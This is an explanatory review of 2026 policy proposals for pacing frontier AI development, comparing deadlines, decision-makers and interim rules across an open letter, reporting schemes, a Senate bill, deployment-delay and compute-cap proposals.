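On 28 July, employees of leading laboratories published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The letter sets no deadline and does not specify who would decide or what would happen without a decision, because its purpose is to prepare for a slowdown, not to start one. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, defends this approach, arguing that cooperation will come too late or take a much worse form if nobody prepares for it. In November, Leicht wrote that nobody yet knew what pacing would mean in practice.

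Kolt and colleagues give a much fuller account of what developers should report and to whom. They ask whether reports should be due at a fixed time or when a model reaches a threshold, but leave the question open. Government recipients would decide how to respond, but the proposal sets no deadline for that decision and does not restrict the model in the meantime.

A bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal goes further. Developers could not deploy their AI systems until they had disclosed information about them, according to *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) by MIRI, a research institute that favours strict limits on AI. This requirement would do little about a model that the company never planned to release.

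The most detailed default comes from a post on the forum LessWrong, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), which proposes that a developer file a digital fingerprint of each new version of a powerful model with an auditor. For a fixed number of days, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90, staff could use that version only for safety testing. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early, for instance to counter a harmful model already causing damage, and an official body would later confirm or revoke the permission. Training could continue throughout, so the proposal would not help if the danger was theft of the weights.

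Other proposed rules don't require judging whether individual models are safe. Lifland and colleagues suggest that companies might use only models at least nine months old for AI research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping the share of computing power that a company spends on making AI more capable. It estimates that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a rapid self-reinforcing rise in AI capabilities, by about a year. An auditor can check a model's age or a share of computing power far more easily than a claim that a model is safe. But a developer could obey either rule and still have a dangerous model that it could not protect.

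| Proposal | Deadline | Who decides | What happens meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: power to block | None | The government | Not settled |
| Amodei: waiting period | 60–90 days at first | An agency can extend it | The new model may not improve future ones |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | None | Nobody named | Not settled |
| Kolt and colleagues | Left open | Government recipients | Not settled |
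| annawang | 10 days at first | An auditor, for emergency exceptions | Safety testing only; training continues |
| Lifland and colleagues: age limit | About nine months | The rule itself | The model may not help with AI research |
| Larsen and Dean | Continuous | The rule itself; an auditor checks | A cap on computing power for capability research |

Lifland and colleagues believe the US government could require companies to slow down with almost no further preparation. That may be true of the practical arrangements, but no federal statute clearly gives officials the power to stop a training run.

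Congress would therefore have to act. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the prospects for legislation to change when Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, although the White House may resist. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, found that Amodei's proposals were received coldly outside Anthropic. Amodei wants any federal law mainly to set minimum standards, so California could still adopt the stricter ones its governor has recommended.
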